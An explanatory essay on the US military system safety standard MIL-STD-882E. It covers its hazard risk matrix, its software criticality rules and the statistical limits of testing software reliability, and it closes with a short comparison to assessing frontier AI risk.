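# Requiring more rigorous assurance instead of estimating failure probability: MIL-STD-882E and frontier AI

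## What is a risk assessment, and what happens when the probability is missing?

A risk assessment is a structured judgment about what could go wrong with a system, how much harm would follow and how likely that harm is. Engineers make such assessments for refineries, aircraft, weapons and medical devices. In the US military, they follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, and rate hardware hazards by severity and probability. For software, they instead set the amount of analysis and testing by how bad a failure could be and how much control the software has, because the Department holds that historical data cannot supply a probability of failure for a software function. Policymakers face a similar problem with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because the harms that worry people most have no track record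 from which to compute a likelihood.

The standard is still in force. GlobalSpec's catalog entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as the active edition. Slides from 2024, published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), describe a working group that was to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace it with a non-government one, or combine the two.

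### Severity, probability and the matrix

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. The Department of Defense calls the accident a mishap, meaning an unintended event or series of events that causes death, injury, damage or loss. For example, a corroded gas pipe is a hazard, and if it causes an explosion, the explosion is a mishap. The assessment starts with hazards because engineers can look for them before an accident happens.

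For each hazard they first pick a severity category, the grade of how bad the mishap would be. Catastrophic (1) starts at one death, one permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million. Critical (2) covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put at least three people in the hospital, or losses from $1 million up to $10 million. Marginal (3) starts at an injury that costs a day of work or at $100,000, and Negligible (4) covers everything below that. The top category has no ceiling, so one death and ten thousand deaths get the same grade. Some industries stretch the scale for this reason. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes how companies plot scenarios with tens, hundreds or thousands of deaths on an extended chart and demand several redundant layers of protection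 against them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.)

The next step is to assign a probability level, which grades how likely the mishap is. The levels run from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), with a sixth, Eliminated (F), for hazards that no longer exist. Each is described in words; Remote, for instance, means unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An optional appendix adds example numbers. Such numbers need a stated exposure, such as the life of one item, a flight hour or a missile firing, because a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight is a very different risk from a one-in-a-thousand chance per decade.

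A risk matrix is the grid that combines the two grades into one risk level. This is the military version, with the example numbers added:

| Probability of the mishap | Example numbers | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
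| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A Catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium unless engineers remove it, and training and protective clothing do not count as removal. A system with a High risk is still allowed, but an official with the right authority must formally accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also agree.

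The probability thresholds in MIL-STD-882E are less scientific than they look. According to an older NDIA presentation, the committee that set them had too few levels to lower the probability tenfold at each step, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed too small to reach. The Remote level therefore spans a factor of a thousand, and two hazards can share a rating even if one is several hundred times more likely than the other.

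### A valve with a known record

Suppose a chemical plant has a pipe that carries toxic gas and a motor-operated valve that must close if the pipe leaks. If the valve sticks open during a leak, an operator could die. One possible death makes the severity Catastrophic.

For the probability, the engineer can turn to experience. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, compiled failure reports on motor-operated valves at US commercial nuclear plants. Between 1998 and 2022, valves that operate at most 20 times a year failed to open or close 686 times in 958,420 attempts:

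686 ÷ 958,420 ≈ 0.00072, or about one failure in 1,400 attempts.

That is the chance that a valve fails, but the matrix uses the chance of a mishap. A valve that fails to close is dangerous only in a safety system that needs it closed, according to the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary. So the engineer also has to estimate how often the pipe leaks. If she expects one leak over the life of the plant, the expected number of mishaps is 1 × 0.00072, which falls in the Remote band. A Catastrophic hazard in that band is a Serious risk. If she expects ten leaks, the expected number of mishaps is 0.0072, which falls in the Occasional band and makes the risk High.

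She can also reduce the risk by adding a second valve to the same pipe. Gas then keeps flowing only if both valves stick. If the valves fail independently, the chance of that is 0.00072 × 0.00072, or about one in two million. This lowers the hazard's probability level to Improbable and its risk level to Medium.

People can still disagree about how to use a record this long. The valves failed 47 times in 41,615 attempts in 2000 but only 5 times in 36,471 in 2021, about one-eighth the rate. At the 2000 rate, the plant with one valve and one expected leak would be rated High instead of Serious. The Department of Defense prefers numbers when they are "appropriate and representative", so someone would also have to justify using data from nuclear-plant valves for a chemical plant. Both disagreements are about which data fit the case, and more data can settle them.

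### Failures without a wear-out record

The valve calculation works largely because valves wear out. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation (quoted in Ladkin 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). Parts degrade in many ways and at different speeds, so nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but the failure rate across thousands of valves is predictable. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, treats that rate as constant during a component's useful life and as changing during the burn-in period at the start and the wear-out period at the end.

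A systematic failure comes from a mistake in, for example, the specification, design or operating procedures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as a failure tied "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove.

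Suppose a program now closes the valve, but it stores the gas pressure in a field too small for very high readings. The valve closes every time the pressure is below the field's limit and stays open every time it is above, in every plant that runs the program. The technical report behind the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry puts the probability of a systematic failure like this one at 1 once its conditions are present.

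Such a mistake has no wear-out record because the code is the same on its ten-thousandth run as on its first. Ten thousand successful closings show that very high pressure has been rare so far, which is weak evidence about a plant that runs at higher pressure. If engineers find the mistake, they correct it, and the old failures then belong to a program that no longer exists. When a valve wears out, by contrast, the plant can replace it with a new one of the same type, and Ma's statistics still apply.

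The second valve doesn't help either if the same program controls both valves. Very high pressure then leaves both open, and the one-in-two-million figure is worthless. *Systematic failure*, a glossary entry from the functional-safety firm exida, warns that simple redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

Hardware failures can be systematic as well as random. IEC 61508 counts mistakes in the design and installation of hardware as systematic. Ma lists design errors among the possible causes of valve failures, and human error, mostly in maintenance and procedures, was the second most common group of causes when valves failed to open or close. The valve statistics therefore include systematic failures. Ladkin quotes a claim from IEC 61508 that nobody can accurately quantify systematic failures. That seems too strong for a large population of similar parts used in similar ways for decades,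 because a count of past failures includes those caused by mistakes as well as those caused by wear. The claim is much more persuasive for a new design with a short history, and most safety-critical software is closer to that case.

### Three responses to a missing probability

An engineer without a usable failure record can estimate the probability of failure by judgment, assume that the failure will happen, or require more rigorous assurance when the stakes are higher.

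When data on hardware failures are missing, assessors ordinarily use judgment. The Department of Defense tells them to rely on the verbal descriptions of the probability levels, and another NDIA presentation confirms that numerical assessments are not mandatory. Someone who knows the equipment decides whether "unlikely, but possible" fits. The assessor can then still rank hazards, compare the cost of a repair with the risk it removes, and tell a decision-maker how much risk remains. A stated estimate is also easier to challenge than a vague assurance of safety. But two competent people can choose different levels, and either choice produces an official-looking rating in the matrix.

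One way to avoid guessing the probability of a software failure is to assume the worst. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, did this. According to Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, the edition noted that there was no agreed statistical method for software failures and concluded that their probability "must be assumed to be 100 percent". Applied to the military matrix, this rule would leave only the top row, so every Catastrophic or Critical software hazard would rate High, however carefully the program was written. A manufacturer could improve the rating only by limiting the possible harm or by adding an interlock, a mechanism independent of the software that stops a failure from becoming a mishap. That is a good incentive to build interlocks, but the rule gives no credit for better software. The 2015 version dropped the requirement,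 which Johner Institute calls highly problematic.

The remaining option is to base the amount of assurance work on the consequences of a failure, without estimating its probability. MIL-STD-882E does this for software, using severity and the software's degree of control. Civil aviation takes a similar approach. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools, explains that aerospace engineers calculate failure rates for mechanical and electronic parts but have no agreed way to calculate one for design errors, so they require specific activities to find and remove those errors during development. exida describes the same logic in industrial control, where procedures become stricter as the required level of safety rises.

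This work produces assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is safe enough. Engineers also use the word for the reviews, analyses and tests that produce that confidence. In guidance on software for making medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly describes computer software assurance as a risk-based way to establish confidence and identify where extra rigor is appropriate. Developers can present the results as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The setting is part of the argument because the argument may not hold in a different one. A safety case for the gas valve would have to state the highest pressure in the pipe, and it would no longer be valid if the operator later raised that pressure.

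Completing the required analyses and tests does not show how often the system will fail, and somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The three responses can also be combined. An assessor can require heavy testing of a program, add an interlock in case the testing missed something, and then judge the risk that is left.

Frontier AI raises the same choice, with higher stakes and less experience. The MIRI essay contrasts safety engineers, who usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of their plants, with AI developers, who have benchmarks (standardized tests of what a model can do). Each new model is also a new design, so the history of earlier models carries over only in part, and human extinction, the worst outcome under discussion, has no past cases to count. The essay therefore relies on judgment. It takes the median answer of 5 to 10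 percent from a 2023 survey of AI experts, places it on an enlarged risk matrix and concludes that a mature industry would halt. It acknowledges that other estimates of the same risk differ widely, and it reports no known case of a major AI company publishing a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. A regulator could ask the companies for that estimate, and could also ask for analysis and testing matched to the worst thing a model might do, as the Pentagon asks of the people who write its weapons software.

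## How does MIL-STD-882E decide how much work software needs?

The rule for software takes up about four pages of MIL-STD-882E, in section 4.4, and an optional Appendix B explains how to apply it. The Department of Defense gives software a separate rule because an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Historical data is lacking, and the Department notes that developers usually write software for one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability the way they estimate a valve's.

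The word "solely" means that severity and probability still count. To decide how much work a software function needs, engineers combine severity with how much control the software has over the hardware, rather than with how likely the software is to fail. This gives a number from 1 to 5, the software criticality index (SwCI), which determines the level of rigor, meaning the depth and breadth of analysis and testing required. Probability is considered at the end, when an official has to accept the risk of the complete system, including its hardware and operators.

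A contractor has to follow section 4.4 whenever the contract cites the standard, even if the contract lists no specific safety tasks. A program may change the tables if its Department of Defense component approves, but Appendix B advises that a changed matrix should require at least as much work as the original.

### Grading the software's control

Engineers start with the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one went wrong. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for military buyers and their contractors, distinguishes four cases: the function does not happen, happens incorrectly, happens out of sequence, or happens at the wrong time. These can have different consequences, and the function takes the severity category of the worst one. The guide also recommends searching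 for undocumented functions, which are a particular problem in systems with many commercial off-the-shelf components. The same rule applies to purchased software, because the Department's definition of software includes commercial products and reused code.

Each function that affects safety then gets a software control category, which grades how much control the software has over the hazard:

| Category | Name | What the software does |
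|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in before a mishap |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent protection for every hazardous condition |
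| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not need to act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-related information |

The "someone or something else" can be a person, another program or logic built into a chip, according to the guide's glossary. So one program can protect against the failure of another if the two are independent.

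The same code can fall into different categories in two vehicles because the category depends on what surrounds the code. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that engineers grade older software again when they connect it to a larger group of systems.

It helps to split the chance of a software-caused mishap into two factors. MIL-STD-882E contains no such formula, but it makes the logic of the rule easier to see:

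chance of a mishap = chance that the software fails × chance that the failure leads to a mishap

For most software, nobody has a defensible estimate of the probability that it will fail. The probability that a failure will cause a mishap depends on backups, reaction times and operators, which engineers can examine in the design. The software control category is a rough grade of that second probability, and the required analysis and testing are meant to reduce the probability of failure.

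Choosing a category still takes judgment. For example, the Department's notes on category 1 mention parallel processors and multiple interfaces, which have more to do with complexity than with control. Two engineers could also disagree about whether an operator has enough time to react, though they can settle much of that disagreement by studying the design or timing the reaction.

### From severity and control to a list of tasks

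The software safety criticality matrix combines the two grades:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 4 Influential | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 | SwCI 5 |

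Each number requires a minimum set of tasks:

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing |
|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 4 | None | Safety-specific testing |
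| SwCI 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None |

The Department of Defense warns that the software matrix is "not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the hardware matrix. A High rating in the hardware matrix means that a design has a high risk, while a SwCI of 1 only means that a function needs the most work. The function may turn out to be very safe once that work is done.

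The amount of work depends on both the severity of the possible harm and the software's degree of control. In the Catastrophic column, the index ranges from 1 to 3 for software that has any bearing on safety. An autonomous function that could at worst cause a minor injury gets SwCI 3, and so does a function that could contribute to a death but only gives an operator background information. No degree of control can make a Marginal function require more work than SwCI 3, or a Negligible one more than SwCI 4. Because the Catastrophic category has no upper limit, software that could kill thousands of people requires no more work than software that could kill one driver, if both have the same degree of control.

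At SwCI 3, a contractor has to check whether the requirements are right. SwCI 2 adds analysis of the design, and SwCI 1 adds analysis of the code. This order makes sense if the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities are right that unclear, incorrect or missing requirements are the main cause of software defects, though they give no data for that claim.

### The brakes of a military truck

Suppose that software controls the brakes of a military truck. If the brakes fail, somebody could die, so the severity is Catastrophic.

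In the simplest design, the software alone decides when to brake, and if it fails, nothing else can stop the truck in time. This puts the software in category 1 with an index of SwCI 1, so the contractor must analyze everything down to the code.

The engineers then add a separate monitor that detects a missing brake command and applies a backup brake in time. This moves the software to category 2, but the index stays at SwCI 1, so the contractor must do as much analysis as before, even though the truck is safer.

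To reach SwCI 2, the designers have to reduce the software's control further, to category 3. The software now only requests braking, a separate controller has to complete the command, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover every way braking could fail. The contractor no longer has to analyze the code but must still analyze the requirements, architecture and design, and test in depth.

Finally, suppose another program only shows the driver how worn the brake pads are, and the driver does not need to react to avoid a crash. That program is in category 4, and its index is SwCI 3.

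Not all displays rank this low. If a display warns the driver that brake pressure has dropped and that she must pull the emergency brake at once, a missing or late warning could lead directly to a crash. The display then belongs in category 2 and gets SwCI 1, so software that only shows text can need the same code analysis as software that operates the brakes.

The result changes if we replace the truck with a slow depot vehicle whose brake failure could permanently injure somebody but not kill them. The severity is then Critical, and the four designs get SwCI 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first backup now saves work, because moving from category 1 to category 2 removes the need for code analysis.

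The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend a related exercise for engineers who draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a mishap. The engineers set the software's probability of failure to one and see how this affects the rest of the tree. If the truck's backup brake fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, the calculated probability of a mishap in an emergency is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001. Without the backup, it is 1. The exercise shows how much the truck's safety depends on the software, and therefore where another backup would help most. Neither number is a forecast, because nobody expects the software to fail every time.

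### What the tasks involve

MIL-STD-882E describes the work for each index in a single sentence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a road-vehicle safety standard in military projects, criticizes the military standard for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk. The Joint Services guide supplies much of the missing detail in a table that assigns tasks to levels 4 to 1, one level for each SwCI.

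Programs at every level have to keep a database of hazards, analyze what could go wrong with the system and its functions, and review reports of software problems. About 25 more development and testing tasks apply at level 4, and just over 50 at level 1. Level 4 is thus more demanding than the phrase "safety-specific testing" suggests, since it includes tracing each safety requirement to the hazard behind it, testing small units of code separately, and reviewing every test case for safety.

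The higher levels add more searching tests. Suppose the truck should brake if the driver presses the pedal or a sensor detects an obstacle, as long as the truck is moving. A programmer types "and" where "or" belongs, so the truck brakes only if the driver presses the pedal and the sensor detects an obstacle. Whether the tests reveal the mistake depends on the kind of coverage they must achieve:

- At levels 3, 2 and 1, the tests must achieve statement coverage, which means running every line of code at least once. A single test with the pedal pressed, an obstacle ahead and the truck moving runs the braking line. The truck brakes, and the mistake stays hidden.
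- At levels 2 and 1, they must also achieve condition/decision coverage. Each condition has to be true in one test and false in another, and so does the overall result. A second test with no pedal, no obstacle and a parked truck is enough. The software passes again.
- At level 1, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself. One of them has the pedal pressed, no obstacle and the truck moving. The truck fails to brake, and the tester finds the mistake.

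A sensible tester would probably try that last case anyway. In a program with thousands of such decisions, the coverage requirement makes thorough testing depend less on the tester's judgment. But coverage measures only the code that exists. If nobody thought to require braking for obstacles, full coverage of the pedal logic would not reveal the omission.

Level 1 adds only about five tasks to those of level 2, but they are laborious. Engineers go through the safety-critical code in detail, looking for possible faults and unused code. They follow each safety function through the program to check that every path ends where it should. They also verify that every variable and functional statement in the critical modules has a predefined behavior, which is hard to apply to a neural network. The guide's questions for the code analysis include whether two processes could block each other and freeze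 the software's control of a critical function, and whether corrupted data could lead to an incorrect decision.

Programs can limit this work by separating critical code from the rest. At levels 2 and 1, designers must partition the functions that need more rigor from those that need less. When a safety function changes, any non-safety code that isn't partitioned from it must go through the same level of retesting as the safety code.

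The guide lists reviews of the requirements, design and code by people outside the development team, but the customer decides whether to require them, even at level 1. If the customer doesn't, a contractor can complete all the standard level 1 tasks without an outsider checking the code.

The customer also has to put the tasks in the contract, because otherwise the contractor has no contractual basis for doing them. The customer and contractor may adjust the table, preferably by changing which levels a task applies to instead of rewording the task. In the guide's example, a program with a tight budget, a short schedule and an extraordinary number of minor safety requirements reviews only the requirements whose failure could have Catastrophic or Critical consequences. The customer must approve the change and the reasons for it.

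### When the work is missing

If a contractor leaves some of the required work undone, or the contract never specified it, the Department of Defense requires the program to record a risk, even if nobody has found a defect. The risk is High for missing SwCI 1 tasks, Serious for SwCI 2, Medium for SwCI 3 and Low for SwCI 4.

The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment and seek acceptance of the risk, and document the decision. A separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, determines who may accept the risk.

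If the truck's contractor skips the code analysis for software in category 1, for example, the program records a High risk. The software may be flawless, but it gets this rating because nobody has done enough work to know. The program can still go ahead, but the people who want to skip the work have to ask somebody else to take responsibility for the missing evidence. This is sensible for a military that may need a weapon before the analysis is finished. It also means that nobody has to prove the software dangerous to raise an objection.

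This rule is rather crude, though. Missing one SwCI 1 task leads to the same High rating as missing all of them, so a program that has already skipped one has less reason to complete the others. The rule can also be too weak a deterrent, because a manager who is short of time may find it easier to get a signature accepting the risk than to pay for months of analysis. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities acknowledge that budgets and schedules may influence which tasks a program keeps, and warn that this will probably increase the safety risk. They also recommend reassessing an accepted risk before the next contract, so that one signature does not excuse the missing tasks indefinitely.

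The risk recorded for skipping the required work falls quickly as software has less control. Software in category 4 that could contribute to a death has an index of SwCI 3, so if the contractor does none of the required work, the program records a Medium risk. In the hardware matrix, a Catastrophic hazard gets a Medium rating only if the chance of the mishap is below one in a million. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, because one describes the software's contribution and the other describes the whole mishap. Still, Medium is a mild rating for doing none of the work if the engineers have overestimated the operator's independence from the display. The rest of the rule works only if the control category is right, and the engineers choose it early, when they know least about the finished system.

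The risk does not automatically become Low when the contractor completes the work. Safety engineers and developers examine the results, judge how confident they are in each safety function, and add their findings to the risk assessment for the whole system. The Department claims only that successful work "may" reduce the likelihood that software contributes to a mishap.

### Rating the defects that the work uncovers

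Analysis and testing often reveal defects, and some may remain when the system is otherwise ready. Appendix B contains an optional table for rating them. It asks how bad the mishap could be and how many protections are left if the defect occurs. A protection is either an interlock or an action by a person. The main criteria are:

| Risk level | Defect behind a possible Catastrophic or Critical mishap | Defect behind a possible Marginal or Negligible mishap |
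|---|---|---|
| High | Leads directly to the mishap, or no interlock remains | Not used |
| Serious | One interlock or human action remains | Leads directly to the mishap |
| Medium | Two remain | Influences the mishap and leaves a single point of failure |
| Low | Three remain | Two remain |

Suppose the truck's software loses a brake command whenever two sensor messages arrive at the same time. If nothing else can stop the truck, the defect is a High risk. If the driver can still pull an emergency brake, the risk is Serious. An independent automatic backup would make it Medium, and a second would make it Low.

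This is easy to apply and requires no failure rate for the software, but its ratings do not match the hardware matrix well. A defect that leads directly to a Negligible mishap, such as a bruise, is Serious in this table, whereas the hardware matrix never rates a Negligible hazard above Medium. The table can also give a lower rating than the matrix. A defect that could contribute to a death is Low if three protections remain, but the matrix never rates a Catastrophic hazard below Medium unless engineers have eliminated it.

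The mismatch arises because the table counts protections without considering how well they work. Imagine that the sensor messages coincide once in the life of the truck. One design has three independent protections, each of which fails 1 time in 10. All three fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Another design has a single interlock that fails 1 time in 10,000. Its defect is ten times less likely to cause a crash, but the table rates it Serious and the first design's defect Low. The hardware matrix ranks the two trucks in the opposite order. On its example numbers, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death just reaches the Occasional level and is a High risk, while a 1-in-10,000 chance is Serious.

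Counting human actions as equal to interlocks is also questionable. Elsewhere in the standard, the Department of Defense ranks procedures and training as the least effective way to reduce risk, and advises programs not to rely on them alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical. A driver who has to find the emergency brake in a panic is probably less reliable than an automatic backup.

These faults have limited effect because the table is only guidance. When officials accept a risk, they must use the hardware matrix and the rule about missing work, unless the Department has approved alternatives. A program could still use the table to decide which defects to repair first. For that purpose, a rough count of the remaining protections is better than no ranking, as long as someone checks that the protections are independent and work.

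### How the standard got here, and where it is going

The amount of detail in the standard has changed with the Pentagon's views on how to buy weapons. Through edition C, the standard included descriptions of system safety tasks for contractors. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) followed the principles of acquisition reform and moved these descriptions to a separate reference work, the Defense Acquisition Deskbook. If a contract cited edition D without further detail, only a short set of general requirements applied.

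Government and industry later asked for the task descriptions back, and edition E restored them in May 2012. The Department of Defense also lists software safety techniques and practices among that edition's additions. Most of the restored tasks remain optional, and a contract has to name each one it requires. The software rule is stronger because it is in the mandatory part of the standard. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022) confirmed that edition E was still valid.

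By then, officials had begun to consider a replacement. Federal agencies are supposed to use non-government standards when that is lawful and practical, and the working group on the standard's future, which first met in 2021, began by looking for one. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the group identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential criteria, including a formal requirement to accept risks and coverage of hardware, software and people. Only one candidate, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010, seemed promising enough for a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022 because, among other shortcomings, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a known hazard. The council that oversees defense standards then asked the group to consult outside standards bodies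 more widely and to identify the gaps in edition E.

The Department issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 in response to a different concern, civilian harm. The Secretary of Defense had approved a plan to reduce such harm in military operations, and the plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programs to identify the relevant requirements. Hales lists no change to the rule for software.

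DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group found 62 gaps and gave each a priority. The working group scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 to review them. DeLuca and Vega do not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern software.

At that point, the working group still had to recommend a revision, and the standards council had to approve it. If both did, the Air Force would prepare edition F in increments and plan an edition G. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited edition E in a supplement to its safety rules on 1 May 2026.

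## Why is software not given a failure probability?

The Department of Defense says it lacks the historical data to estimate how often software fails. Testers could try to collect the data by running the software before anyone depends on it. This works for modest reliability targets, but testing for the failure rates that regulators demand of the most dangerous equipment would take hundreds of thousands of years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) made this argument for software that controls machines such as aircraft and reactors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion for complex software in general.

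Software can have a failure probability because chance affects which inputs it receives. Butler and Finelli accept that software reliability is meaningless in the sense that a program either contains a mistake or doesn't, but nobody can fully predict the inputs to a program in use. The truck software in the previous section loses a brake command every time two sensor messages arrive together, and how often they do is a matter of chance. Rushby, in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, therefore considers it perfectly reasonable to talk about the probability that software will fail, though that probability is hard to determine.

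### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose each input has the same small chance p of making a program fail, and the program handles K inputs an hour. The chance that it gets through t hours without failing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Kt times. When p is small, this is almost exactly

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt),

where λ = pK is the failure rate per hour. A program with a high failure rate is unlikely to pass a long test, so a clean test is evidence against high rates. To find out how high the rate could plausibly be, we look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

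e^(−λt) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ t ≈ 3 ÷ t

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after t hours without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Turning the formula around gives the length of test needed for a given claim:

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies at once |
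|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 13 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The copies have to face different situations, because 1,000 copies that process the same inputs amount to a single test.

The last row is the one that matters for airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many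 critical systems.

Butler and Finelli get even longer times because they calculate the average wait to see one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, that wait is more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies.

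Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an opinion about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no opinion to begin with, the chance that the program survives another t hours after T clean hours is

T ÷ (T + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. An observer who already has a favorable opinion of the software can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that opinion. In one example, an observer who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, after testing for only 1,000, has to believe that claim before the test starts.

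### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation is only valid if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose the truck's brake software runs for 30,000 hours on dry roads without failing, which gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 hours. The army then sends the truck somewhere cold, where it spends 1 percent of its time on ice. If the software has a mistake that makes it fail once in every 10 hours on ice, the overall failure rate is

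0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 hours.

This is ten times the bound, even though nobody made an arithmetic error. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can't convert a reliability figure from one environment to another because they don't know how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. An engineer can test a steel beam under more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold a lighter load. But software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, so a program's passing a hard test is weak evidence that it will pass an easier one.

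The failure rate also has to stay constant. If it changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point, which Butler and Finelli say would take even more testing.

The bound also holds only if every failure is noticed. If the people or programs checking the results miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ t. This has become a bigger problem as computers have become cheaper. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, so the limit is increasingly whether the simulated environment and the checking of answers are trustworthy.

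Software that receives input infrequently can be much easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can simulate more than a million years of use in little more than a year. Butler and Finelli calculate that this would be enough to check even their one-in-a-billion requirement. They doubt that this exception helps much, because a flight control system handles 10 or more inputs a second, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

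A system that acts only in emergencies is also easier to test. For a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the relevant figure is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the program fails when needed. The same derivation gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ n on this probability after n demands without a failure. Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. Rushby considers 1 in 10,000 roughly the limit of what is feasible.

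### Why repairs and backup programs do not close the gap

In practice, testers repair the mistakes they find. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program is, so testers don't have to start counting again from zero.

The gains become smaller as the program improves, because the mistakes that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the mistakes each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

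Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd mistake alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last mistake would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that repairs never make the program worse, but a repair can introduce a new mistake, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

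Engineers can also try to build a very reliable system from several less reliable programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 3 in a trillion.

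At one input per second, this comes to about 1 failure in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions do not fail independently, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

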